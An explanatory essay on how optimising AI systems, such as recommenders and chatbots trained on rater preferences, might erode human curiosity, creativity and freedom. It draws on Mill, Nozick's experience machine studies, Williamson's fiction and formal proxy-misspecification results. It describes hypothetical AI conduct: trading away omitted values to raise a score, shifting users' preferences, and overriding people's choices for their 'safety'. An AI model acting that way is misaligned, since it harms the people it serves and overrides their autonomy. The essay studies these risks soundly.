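# Human curiosity, creativity and freedom as values that optimising AI systems may threaten

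## What an optimising system is and how it could cost people these goods

An optimising system is a machine or program that selects actions or outputs because they score high on an objective, which is the quantity its makers built or trained it to increase. A satnav that looks for the quickest road is a small example. Larger ones include the programs that choose posts for a social media feed and, with a qualification given below, chatbots. Some ethicists, and some researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm), fear that such systems could leave people less curious, less creative and less free. This could happen even if nobody means harm, the systems work as intended and people like the results.

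Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), hoped in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that machines would free people from repetitive drudgery for more creative pursuits. He also worried about dehumanisation in the same book.

### Objectives and proxies

The managers of a video site, for example, would like viewers to find the videos worth their time, but they can't measure that from server logs. Minutes watched are easy to count, so the engineers train a recommender, a program that picks what to show next, to predict how long a given viewer will watch each candidate video. The video with the longest predicted watch time goes to the top. Watch time is then the objective, and it is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

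The recommender picks the video with the highest expected U, the number of minutes watched. Its calculation leaves out V, what the viewer gets out of those minutes. Often this does no harm, since people tend to watch longer when they enjoy something. But the system scores much higher when someone watches until two in the morning and regrets it than when someone takes ninety seconds to find out how to fix a dripping tap and then closes the laptop.

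Philosophers call something a terminal value when people want it for its own sake, and an instrumental value when they want it because it leads to something else. For everyone at the company, minutes of watch time are an instrumental value. The managers want them because they bring in advertising money and, they hope, track satisfaction. The recommender's training includes no goal beyond the minutes, so a quantity that every human involved values as a means has become the end. Watch time is a crude attempt at value specification, the task of stating what people value well enough for a machine to pursue it safely, or of having the machine learn it.

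Language models, the programs behind chatbots, get their objectives in stages. The developer first trains the model on a vast store of text to predict each next fragment of a word from those before it, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. From these ratings the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a number: the wider the gap between two numbers, the likelier a rater is to prefer the higher. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small adjustments make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. (Developers also use other rewards, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.)

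The ratings are a proxy too. They record which of two answers looked better to a rater, who may well prefer a full solution to a well-chosen hint, regardless of how much the hint would have helped a learner. However, a trained chatbot need not be trying to maximise a score while it talks to someone. Most of the selection happened during training, and that selection shaped the model's habits.

### Four routes to loss

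Here, curiosity means the wish to find out what one does not know, with or without a use for the answer. Creativity means the ability to make things that are new and worth having. Freedom covers both autonomy, which is governing one's life by one's own reasons and aims, and non-domination, which is not being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it.

The simplest way for people to lose one of these goods is for the system's objective to leave it out. Suppose tutoring software is designed to maximise exam marks, and a pupil spends a week finding out why people invented negative numbers and gets lower marks as a result. The objective gives no weight to curiosity, so whenever curiosity and marks compete for the pupil's time, the software will prioritise marks, even though nobody designed it to discourage curiosity.

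Excess help works differently, because the person wanted each piece of it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes the appeal of giving a system an end goal and some constraints and letting it work out the means. Driverless taxis would be useless if riders had to specify every action of the car, though the paper also points out that human control shrinks as the car's autonomy grows. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, finds this division of labour alarming. He argues that if machines drive, write and teach, people will decide only about ends and never about means. How much that matters surely depends on the activity. Few passengers will miss deciding when to turn, but a person who has a machine write a novel about her grandmother gets the novel without most of what made writing it worthwhile.

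Another risk is preference change, in which the system that serves a person's wants also shifts them. The recommender can get a viewer to watch for longer by finding videos that suit her taste, or by slowly giving her a taste for whatever holds attention most easily, and its objective rewards both equally. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites behavioural research in which unpredictable rewards strengthen habits, and connects it with designs that keep people checking and staying. This is evidence about habits, but the argument needs evidence of a change in what people care about. The same analysis covers chatbots, where suggested prompts and follow-up questions smooth and structure the conversation. This may matter for curiosity, because the chatbot supplies questions that the user might otherwise have thought of herself.

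Dependence is the slowest of the four. Green distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill that a machine has taken over, from dependency on machines for jobs that no human could ever do. Suppose a law firm lets a language model draft its contracts. Ten years later, the partners who could draft have retired, the juniors have never learned, and the firm signs contracts it cannot judge. People across a whole society may lose influence in the same way, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment. According to RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, this process is dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic, so organisations should track over time how many humans remain in the groups whose decisions determine outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues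 (2026), reports a related argument that strikes, consumer choice and votes restrain the powerful because economies and states need people, and may restrain them less as AI meets that need.

Omission requires a misaligned system, meaning one that acts in conflict with human goals or values, at least in a wide sense of the term. The tutoring software meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. Excess help and dependence do not require misalignment, and better alignment might even speed up dependence, because people rely most on a machine that seldom fails. Preference change is harder to classify. If the recommender leads a viewer to want what she would have turned down a year ago, it has acted against her old wants and in line with her new ones, so whether it is misaligned depends on which wants count. A laboratory could therefore build systems that do exactly what their users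 ask without reducing excess help or dependence.

### How ethicists and safety researchers describe the loss

Ethicists mostly describe what happens to a person, using the terms autonomy, manipulation (influence that bypasses someone's judgment) and flourishing (a life that goes well as a whole, which on most accounts includes using one's abilities). Green's essay, for example, draws on a reading of Hegel in which a master who can achieve nothing without his slave is himself bound to the slave. Green thinks AI users are heading for the master's position, where they choose goals but cannot reach them unaided. He adds that recommendations and nudges may then shape their goals as well.

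Green also rejects consent as an answer. He argues that if someone tries to sell himself into slavery, other people owe it to him to stop him. The comparison is a stretch, because people can cancel an AI subscription, and preventing them from taking one out also interferes with their freedom. Green's best reply is that the dependence becomes irrevocable once nobody can do the work any more. He does call it irrevocable, but he offers no evidence of how often or how fast that happens.

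Safety researchers tend to start from a misspecified objective, one that leaves out or misstates part of what people want. A system powerful enough to pursue that objective across the world might irreversibly bring about a future that runs smoothly but contains little of value. Researchers who think this way assess the future as a whole, and the natural remedy is a better specification. Their approach accounts for scale and permanence, which are easy to overlook in an essay about one person's dignity. It is harder to apply to the contented dependant, who has everything he asks for. An ethicist can say directly what is wrong with his situation, but a safety researcher has to work out which term was missing from the objective, and that term may be hard to write down. A machine can maximise exam marks, but if what matters is that a person chose for herself, a machine that secures the result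 on her behalf has already failed to achieve what matters.

### Two early statements

Wiener set out the safety researchers' concern in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours. Such a machine acts faster than its makers can understand it. Trouble follows when they have stated its purpose incompletely and cannot step in before it finishes, so Wiener wrote that they need to be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

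In Wiener's factory example, the bottles pile up where people can see them. Wiener noticed that control takes information as well as the power to act, and he compared a lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. This comparison fits curiosity, creativity and freedom better than the factory does, because a society may still be able to switch a system off but have no way to detect that people are asking fewer questions.

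Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared thirteen years earlier, in Astounding Science Fiction (1947). Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Sleek black "humanoids" arrive with a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and offer every home a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen calls to resign because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, but a humanoid tells him the Directive makes this impossible. Early in the story, Underhill mends a sagging screen door and is whistling when he finishes. By the end, he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

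According to *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), the humanoids also take away cooking, because kitchens have sharp tools and hot surfaces. They take away drives in the country too, and even novels, which are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. People who resent this undergo brain surgery that removes the impulse to rebel. The plot includes all four routes: the Directive has no term for freedom, the humanoids' help leaves people nothing to decide, the surgery changes what people want, and human enterprise disappears until nobody could manage without the machines.

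Stoddard also compares the story with Isaac Asimov's robot tales, in which almost the same rules (do no harm, obey, in that order) make human life better. He reads both writers as arguing about the planned economy, with Asimov for it and Williamson against. A simpler difference is in what each counts as harm. If a protector ranks safety above obedience and counts a burnt finger as harm but not a lost choice, it will behave much as the humanoids do. Fiction is useful for testing definitions, though it is not evidence about real machines.

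### The definition in current use

The definition most worth testing comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists in a classification that now has 24 headings. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, uses an adapted version of the scheme. *The AI Risk Repository* gives two causes of "loss of human agency and autonomy": people delegate key decisions to AI systems, or the systems make decisions that diminish human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, become "cognitively enfeebled", or lose "the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". Williamson's surgical patients would not fit the first description, since they feel wonderful, but they would fit the last.

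The taxonomy places loss of agency under human-computer interaction, next to overreliance, and gives misalignment a separate heading. This fits the point that people can lose freedom to a system that works as intended. Creativity appears among the socioeconomic harms, in an entry on the devaluation of human effort. That entry mentions homogenisation, a fall in the collective variety of what many people produce or think. None of the 24 descriptions mentions curiosity.

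Companies acknowledge some of these risks far more often than others. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 25% acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity as a risk, 4% acknowledged loss of human agency, and 2% acknowledged misalignment. These figures are weak evidence of what companies do, because a firm can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and the sample excludes several leading AI developers that are not listed. One plausible reason for the gap between creativity and agency is that creative work has owners who can sue, whereas a person who gradually comes to decide less has no obvious claim against anyone.

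## Are curiosity, creativity and freedom good in themselves?

A hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, could accept that optimising systems will leave people less curious, creative and free, and not mind. Curiosity leads to useful knowledge, creativity to useful or beautiful objects, and freedom lets people arrange their lives to suit themselves. If these goods are valuable only for those results, then people who get the knowledge, the objects and the contentment from a machine have lost nothing, and neither have Williamson's surgical patients.

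If the three goods are terminal values, on the other hand, contentment can't simply replace them, and a value specification that covers only how people feel is incomplete. (The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes much further and claims that losing a single value could ruin the whole future.)

### Mill on individuality

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended individuality, by which he meant living by one's own judgment, desires and character instead of by custom. This is close to what philosophers now call autonomy, though Mill also had originality in mind. His third chapter mixes two arguments that lead to different conclusions once a machine can give good advice.

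One argument, made by Mill, is instrumental. He wanted "different experiments of living" for the same reason that he wanted different opinions, which is that people are fallible. People try things at their own risk, and others copy what works. He granted that custom is evidence of what worked before, but earlier people may have had too narrow an experience, or misread it, or found something that suits most people but not everyone. He expected few experiments to improve on established practice, but he thought that human life would become a "stagnant pool" without those few, and that original people need an atmosphere of freedom to develop. Mill meant this argument to show people who didn't want liberty for themselves what they would gain from other people's liberty.

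A machine that predicts well enough could make the instrumental argument obsolete. Experiments in living are a way to explore options whose worth is unknown, and people don't need to explore if a machine can already predict which options are worthwhile. Mill also compared a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fit only if they are made to measure or the buyer has a warehouseful to choose from. A system with enough data about a person might design a life that suits them very well, without their needing a wide range of options.

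Mill's other argument doesn't depend on results. He called individuality "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness" and complained that most people saw no intrinsic worth in it. He wrote that people exercise judgment, perception and even moral preference only when they choose, so a man who follows an excellent custom merely because it is the custom exercises none of them. Mill allowed that such a man might stay on a good path and out of harm's way, but asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He thought that for anyone with tolerable common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his life is the best one, only because "it is his own mode".

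Mill also imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and say prayers. He thought that replacing even the men and women of his own day with them would be a considerable loss, though he called those people "starved specimens" of what nature could produce. The passage is of limited help here because Mill was imagining machines in place of people, and the harder case is people who live comfortably among machines. His example of the man on the good path fits that case better.

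A hedonist can still question whether Mill showed that individuality is good apart from the happiness it brings. Part of his argument for exercising our mental powers is instrumental, since he compared them to muscles, which improve with use. Choosing is also often pleasant. Mill was a utilitarian who took happiness as the ultimate standard, so he presented individuality as a part of happiness. Testing whether it has value apart from how it feels would require a case in which someone has the same feelings without making the choices.

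### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that lets neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that she feels as if she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she floats in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a version from 1989 in which she forgets having plugged in. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asked whether the reader would plug in for life, and expected the answer to be no.

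His argument against hedonism has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If pleasure is all that matters to people, they have no reason to turn down whatever gives them most of it.
2. The machine gives them more pleasure than ordinary life does.
3. People do have a reason to turn the machine down.
4. So pleasure is not all that matters to them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is true because Nozick stipulated it. The dispute is over premise 3 and the further step from what matters to people to what is good for them. Most people care about wealth, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that doesn't show that people who don't are making a mistake. The article's preferred version of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, in which so many people care about living in reality because it is in fact good for them. The strength of this version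 depends on how much better that explanation is than the competing ones.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to enter the tank. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to the question of whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave, kind or witty. And they want contact with something deeper than a world that other people have made up. The first reason applies directly to creativity, because the woman in the tank has not written a novel. She may be as curious as ever, but what she comes to believe about her surroundings is false.

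Roger Crisp, himself a hedonist, offers a comparison that involves all three goods. One life is pleasant and autonomously chosen, and includes writing a great novel and making important scientific discoveries. The other feels exactly the same, but a machine produces the experiences. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, and most people find this hard to believe.

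Hedonists answer that the reluctance has other sources. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the ones that seem to be about something else. On his account, people want real achievements because achievements have tended to please them, and the desire persists even when following it no longer brings more pleasure. This answer depends on the theory that pleasure drives all motivation, and people who knowingly turn down a lifetime of extra pleasure look like counterexamples.

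A less ambitious reply is that people don't keep to the terms of the thought experiment. Some worry that the machine will break down, although Nozick's machine works perfectly. Others say that they have responsibilities to their families, which is a moral reason for refusing and doesn't show what would be good for the person herself. Guido Löhr found similar failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and in 39% of the laypeople.

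### Tests for status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested for it in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing Nozick's thought experiment. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retells, a stranger apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks if you would like to be unplugged.

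De Brigard put this choice to 72 American undergraduates, in three groups that were told different things about their real lives. Of those told nothing, 54% chose to unplug. The figure was 13% among those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and 50% among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% as the result of the reversal, but that figure comes from the prison version, where anyone might prefer the machine whether or not it was the status quo.

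The Monaco scenario is more informative. If people cared a great deal about reality and not at all about familiarity, nearly everyone should have left, but half stayed. Hedonism doesn't explain their staying either, because a rich artist's life in Monaco is presumably at least as pleasant as a student's. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also cites risk aversion.

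Reversing the story doesn't remove the bias, though, because it makes the machine the familiar option. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to build a neutral case. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios. In Nozick's original, 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. In the most neutral scenario, students chose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside it without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. He had to spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he wouldn't remember the choice. About 55% of the 77 students given this scenario said the machine would be best for him.

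The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers attributed 12 points of the rise to making the status quo neutral, another 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 16 to removing irrelevant factors from Nozick's story. Status quo bias therefore explains only part of the reluctance to choose the machine.

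However, the Boris case is a flawed test of hedonism. His machine life is much more fun than his real one, so a student who values both reality and pleasure could still send him to the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reran the case with 81 people recruited online and told them that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought, despite the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

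The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too quick to dismiss this result on the grounds that Rowland offered no option for saying that the lives were equally good. Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought so should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that even a slight reason is enough to decide between lives that otherwise seem equally good. Someone who is almost sure that only pleasure counts should still choose reality, just in case, if doing so loses them no pleasure. The result therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but does not show how much. Given Weijers's result as well, the most likely interpretation is Rowland's own, that many people value contact with reality but value a large amount of pleasure more.

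Some of that weight may come from attachment to other people. Basil Smith objected to De Brigard that leaving the machine means losing one's friends and home, and that wanting to keep them is not a bias. In the same 2019 talk, Weijers reported that 58% of 140 Americans would turn down a permanent place in a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine. When he told a separate group of 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, only 32% would turn it down. Many of those who refuse the machine seem to care more about staying with people they love than about reality as such.

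These experiments provide little evidence about freedom or creativity, because almost all of them vary whether a life is real and how pleasant it is. The closest they come to testing freedom is a change of wording between two rounds of Weijers's surveys. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 (60%) chose the machine for Boris. In 2012 he told students that people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and about 55% chose it. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Real choice may also not have mattered much to these students, or they may have skimmed one clause of a long story.

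Because of these experiments, the experience machine is no longer regarded as a decisive argument, but they haven't shown that pleasure is all that matters. They also don't address a case that is closer to what AI might bring. Nozick went on to imagine a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result that a person would have produced. If it produces a novel, the novel is real and nobody is deceived, but the person didn't write it.

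### When machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the extreme case, a "solved world" in which machines meet every practical need and nobody has to do anything for the sake of its results. People might not even need to bring up their own children. Bostrom suggests that if a robot would teach a child better and never lose patience, a parent who insisted on doing it would be selfish.

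Purpose is the value most obviously at risk. Bostrom answers partly that people can have artificial purposes, goals they take on or give one another so as to have something to strive for. A goal can include the condition that a person reach it without a machine's help, so no machine can do it for her. Some purposes might also remain without being created artificially, such as keeping a promise to do something oneself.

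He treats interestingness separately because boredom differs from boringness. Boredom is a feeling, and sufficiently advanced technology could abolish it. But a life in which the same few things happened over and over might be objectively boring even if the person living it was always fascinated. This counts against such a life only if novelty is good in itself, rather than just a way of keeping people entertained. The distinction matters when specifying an AI system's values, because a system designed to reduce reported boredom could succeed completely without making anyone's life less boring.

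The idea of artificial purposes draws heavily on the work of Bernard Suits, a Canadian philosopher who in the 1970s defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule that makes the task harder because the rule makes golf possible. Suits thought that people in a utopia with no work left to do would play games. They would still have reason to play if machines were better at it, because players want to overcome the difficulty themselves, just as people kept doing the high jump after aircraft were invented.

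That example comes from *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), Harvey Lederman's guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has had fits of dread about automation since ChatGPT's release, and in the essay he tries to find out whether they are justified. He prefers to call Suits's games "artificial projects", since they include learning a piano piece, running a marathon and racing to the South Pole.

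Jason Polak objected in a comment on the post that most people need aims beyond games. He added that spectators care that a human is jumping, but with art they care about the product. Lederman answered that academics may be worse than most at finding meaning outside work, and that people could come to value human art differently. This seems partly right, since chess is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat the world champion. But chess was always a game. Someone who spends her life looking for a cure that a machine could give her tomorrow is no longer doing what a medical researcher does now, even if she finds it absorbing.

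Lederman discusses discovery using the example of Robert Falcon Scott, who reached the South Pole in January 1912 to find that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. Scott wrote of the awful place he had reached "without the reward of priority". Nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen, and if machines make every intellectual discovery first, no human life can be a life of discovery. Lederman once thought this would be an irreparable loss. He changed his mind after imagining that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Fleming's life would be no worse for it, since he would still have saved the same people, so Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about.

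The Fleming example isn't enough to support his argument. Even if an alien discovered penicillin first, Fleming still worked it out himself, and his discovery was useful because nobody on Earth had the answer. In a world of superior machines, people could ask for the answer, so a human discoverer would lose independence and usefulness as well as priority. Penicillin is also an awkward choice, because the value of saving thousands of lives would far outweigh any value the discovery had in itself. A theorem with no applications would have been a fairer test.

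Lederman thinks it plausible that understanding some truths, about mathematics or the nature of our existence, would still be good in itself even if someone or something else had discovered them first. Mill had made a similar point. He asked whether human intellect would cease to be necessary "if there were nothing new to be done", and replied that people would still need to know why they do the old things, or they would do them "like cattle". So human discovery can still be worthwhile when machines get there first, provided that people can follow what the machines have found. For anyone who wants to understand, being unable to follow would be much worse than coming second. Lederman shares Douglas Hofstadter's fear that people won't be able to, and that even a gentle superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

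Lederman holds that service, work which meets other people's significant needs, is clearly good in itself, and that its end would be a real loss, though not a loss overall. He thinks most work is bad, and he sees a kind of narcissism in regretting the end of other people's suffering because you can no longer be a hero. He compares his own feeling to grief for the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have words for every phase of the chestnut, and the old people miss what is disappearing, but they don't wish to go back fifty years, when food was less certain.

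Lederman distinguishes grief from overall loss, so a hedonist can't use his calm as evidence that nothing of value disappears. He says that something valuable does disappear, but thinks that love, friendship, art and wonder could outweigh it. Another person could accept all his premises and weigh the loss against these goods differently.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more cheerful in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He thinks a task isn't meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. He notes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He expects meaning to come mostly from relationships. Lederman also quotes his remark that hunter-gatherers might have imagined life to be "meaningless without hunting".

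Amodei is surely right that people can enjoy what they do badly. But a mediocre doctor is still needed today because the best doctor in the world can't treat everyone, and she would no longer be needed if an AI could. The hunters are a weak precedent for a similar reason, since their descendants replaced one kind of necessary work with others. If people in a solved world are happy, that may be because they no longer miss what they have lost, as the young people of Val Camonica don't miss the dialect.

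Creativity depends more than curiosity or freedom on being first and being needed, because it means making things that are both new and worth having. Discovery is the part of creativity most exposed to competition from AI, since only one person can be the first to prove a theorem. Art is safer, because AI could write any number of novels without writing the one a particular woman would have written about her grandmother, although she may be the only person who wants it. Curiosity doesn't depend on being first or useful. A child who works out why the moon changes shape has still discovered something, even if the adults around her already knew. Freedom depends least on being first or needed, if Mill was right that a person's own way of living is best for her because it is hers, though people whom nobody needs may find their freedom harder to defend.

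## What happens to a value that the objective leaves out

An objective that leaves out curiosity, creativity or freedom need not do much harm. Incomplete objectives are everywhere. A satnav has no term for scenery, and drivers who want scenery ignore it. The fear about more capable systems rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people value has many separate parts.
2. Any objective that people give a machine omits some of those parts.
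3. A system that optimises its objective strongly enough will trade away the omitted parts wherever that raises its score.
4. So people will lose the goods that the objective omits.

Yudkowsky went further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), a post for the blog Overcoming Bias, claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He thought that losing any one of several parts of human value would be enough to ruin everything, though he allowed that not every "single blow" would.

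Yudkowsky's examples are minds that share nearly all human values. One lacks only our dislike of repetition, and replays a single excellent experience forever. Another seeks only feelings, such as the feeling of having made a discovery, and becomes its own version of Nozick's experience machine. In a third case the discoveries are real, but the machine that makes them isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky's list of what a good future contains includes sentient beings, enjoyable and varied experiences, and "learning, discovering, freely choosing". That includes curiosity and freedom almost by name, but not creativity, unless it counts as discovering.

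Yudkowsky admitted that the post mostly states a conclusion, and that a full defence would include three-quarters of what he had written for the blog. He did give one reason for the conclusion, which is that human values come from the peculiar history of human evolution, so a machine won't acquire them just by becoming more intelligent.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, supports premise 2 by comparing objectives with contracts. Real contracts leave things out because complete ones would cost too much to write or enforce. Similarly, a developer settles for a reward she can deploy when no known training method can instil the one she would like. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise designers to assume that the machine's reward will always differ from what people want, and to plan for that.

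### Ten units of time

Suppose a machine divides ten units of a woman's time among comfort, safety and free exploration, which means following her own questions wherever they lead. An even split would suit her best, but the machine's objective counts only comfort and safety. The machine therefore keeps moving time out of exploration until comfort and safety have five units each and exploration has none.

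Her loss depends on how the three goods combine. If the value of her time is the sum of their square roots, so that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, it falls 18%, from 5.48 to 4.47. If the value is the product of the three, it falls from 37 to 0, because one of them is now zero. If the value is their plain sum, she loses nothing.

| Comfort | Safety | Exploration | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Product |
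|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 5.48 | 37 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 5.41 | 32 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.24 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4.47 | 0 |

Losing the last unit of exploration accounts for about three-quarters of the damage with square roots and more than half with the product. A system that optimises weakly and stops at the second row does her very little harm.

Early results can also mislead. If she starts with eight units of exploration and one each of comfort and safety, the same machine at first makes her better off on both curved measures, and anyone who checked then would approve of the objective. She still ends up in the bottom row, worse off than when she started.

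### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attributes are feasible, and raising one leaves fewer resources for the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

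The machine's objective is a fixed proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and increases with each of those. The machine changes the world continuously, within the limits on resources, until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing else about how the machine works.

Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have converged.

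The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome is. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, optimising any proxy of the kind described will drive utility to that level or below if any one of the attributes it omits has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the condition fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

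The condition tends to hold when trade-offs get worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase uses. If the sensitivity of every attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, the condition holds, given some technical assumptions. The plain sum in the table does not meet the condition, because a unit of comfort always makes up exactly for a lost unit of exploration.

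According to the paper's summary, optimising an incomplete proxy leads to "arbitrarily low" utility. Pain and debt can get worse more or less indefinitely, but exploration cannot fall below zero. The first theorem still applies, so exploration disappears, but the second theorem may not apply, as in the square-root column, where the figures stop at 4.47.

The paper's own example behaves in much the same way. A recommender affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. When the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. If no attribute can go below zero, the end state has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. Utility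 is then about 14.1 out of a possible 20, a serious but partial loss.

Goods also conflict in the model, because more of one always leaves less room for another. In a real classroom, a pupil's curiosity may improve her marks, and software that maximises marks would then preserve some of it because it helps. The model's objective also stays fixed for ever, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go on to show that people can do better if they keep revising it.

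### Do values add or multiply?

Yudkowsky's stronger claim requires something like the product column, in which the absence of one good removes the value of the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend a version of this in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggesting that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of "happy and free clones" could then fall far short of the best one, as could a future of engineered drones who are happy and varied.

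In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the alternatives is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48. So a future loses most of its possible value if it does badly on one factor, or only fairly well on all of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles, with extinction at zero. On these numbers, anyone who accepts the toy model should give up the certainty of that upper-quartile future for an 8% chance of the near-perfect one and a 92% chance of extinction. I doubt that many people would. The product column would also rate Williamson's surgical patients as no better off than dead, while most people would call their lives badly diminished but still better than death.

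The authors' comparison with a single life also suggests a milder effect. They imagine someone who has good health, friends and money but suffers from severe depression, and suggest that her well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. That would be a large loss from one missing factor, larger than the square roots allow, but not a fall to zero.

The size of the loss also depends on whether hedonists are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A hedonist would say that a rich future of striving and discovery wastes resources by comparison. A designer who wants to know how fragile value is has to take a position on hedonism.

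### Small errors and missing parts

In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether imperfect values would lead to disaster. She observes that the standard examples leave something out entirely, such as boredom or consciousness, which is a mistake people make when they write definitions by hand. Someone describing a face from scratch might forget the nostrils, but a model that has learned from thousands of photographs usually produces something that looks like a face. Grace expects the values of a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to be somewhat off, but much closer to human values than a written list would be.

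The ten-unit example partly supports her. If the machine's objective is a sum of square roots that gives exploration half its proper weight, the woman gets 1.1 units of exploration and keeps 96% of the value she could have had. If value is instead a product, and the objective halves the exponent on exploration, she gets two units and keeps 86%. Underrating a good is therefore far less dangerous than omitting it, even when value is a product.

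But including a term for curiosity or freedom in the objective does not protect that value if enough comfort can always outweigh it. If the objective treats the three goods as interchangeable at a fixed rate, and values exploration at 99% of the other two, the machine will move every unit out of exploration, because each move raises the score slightly.

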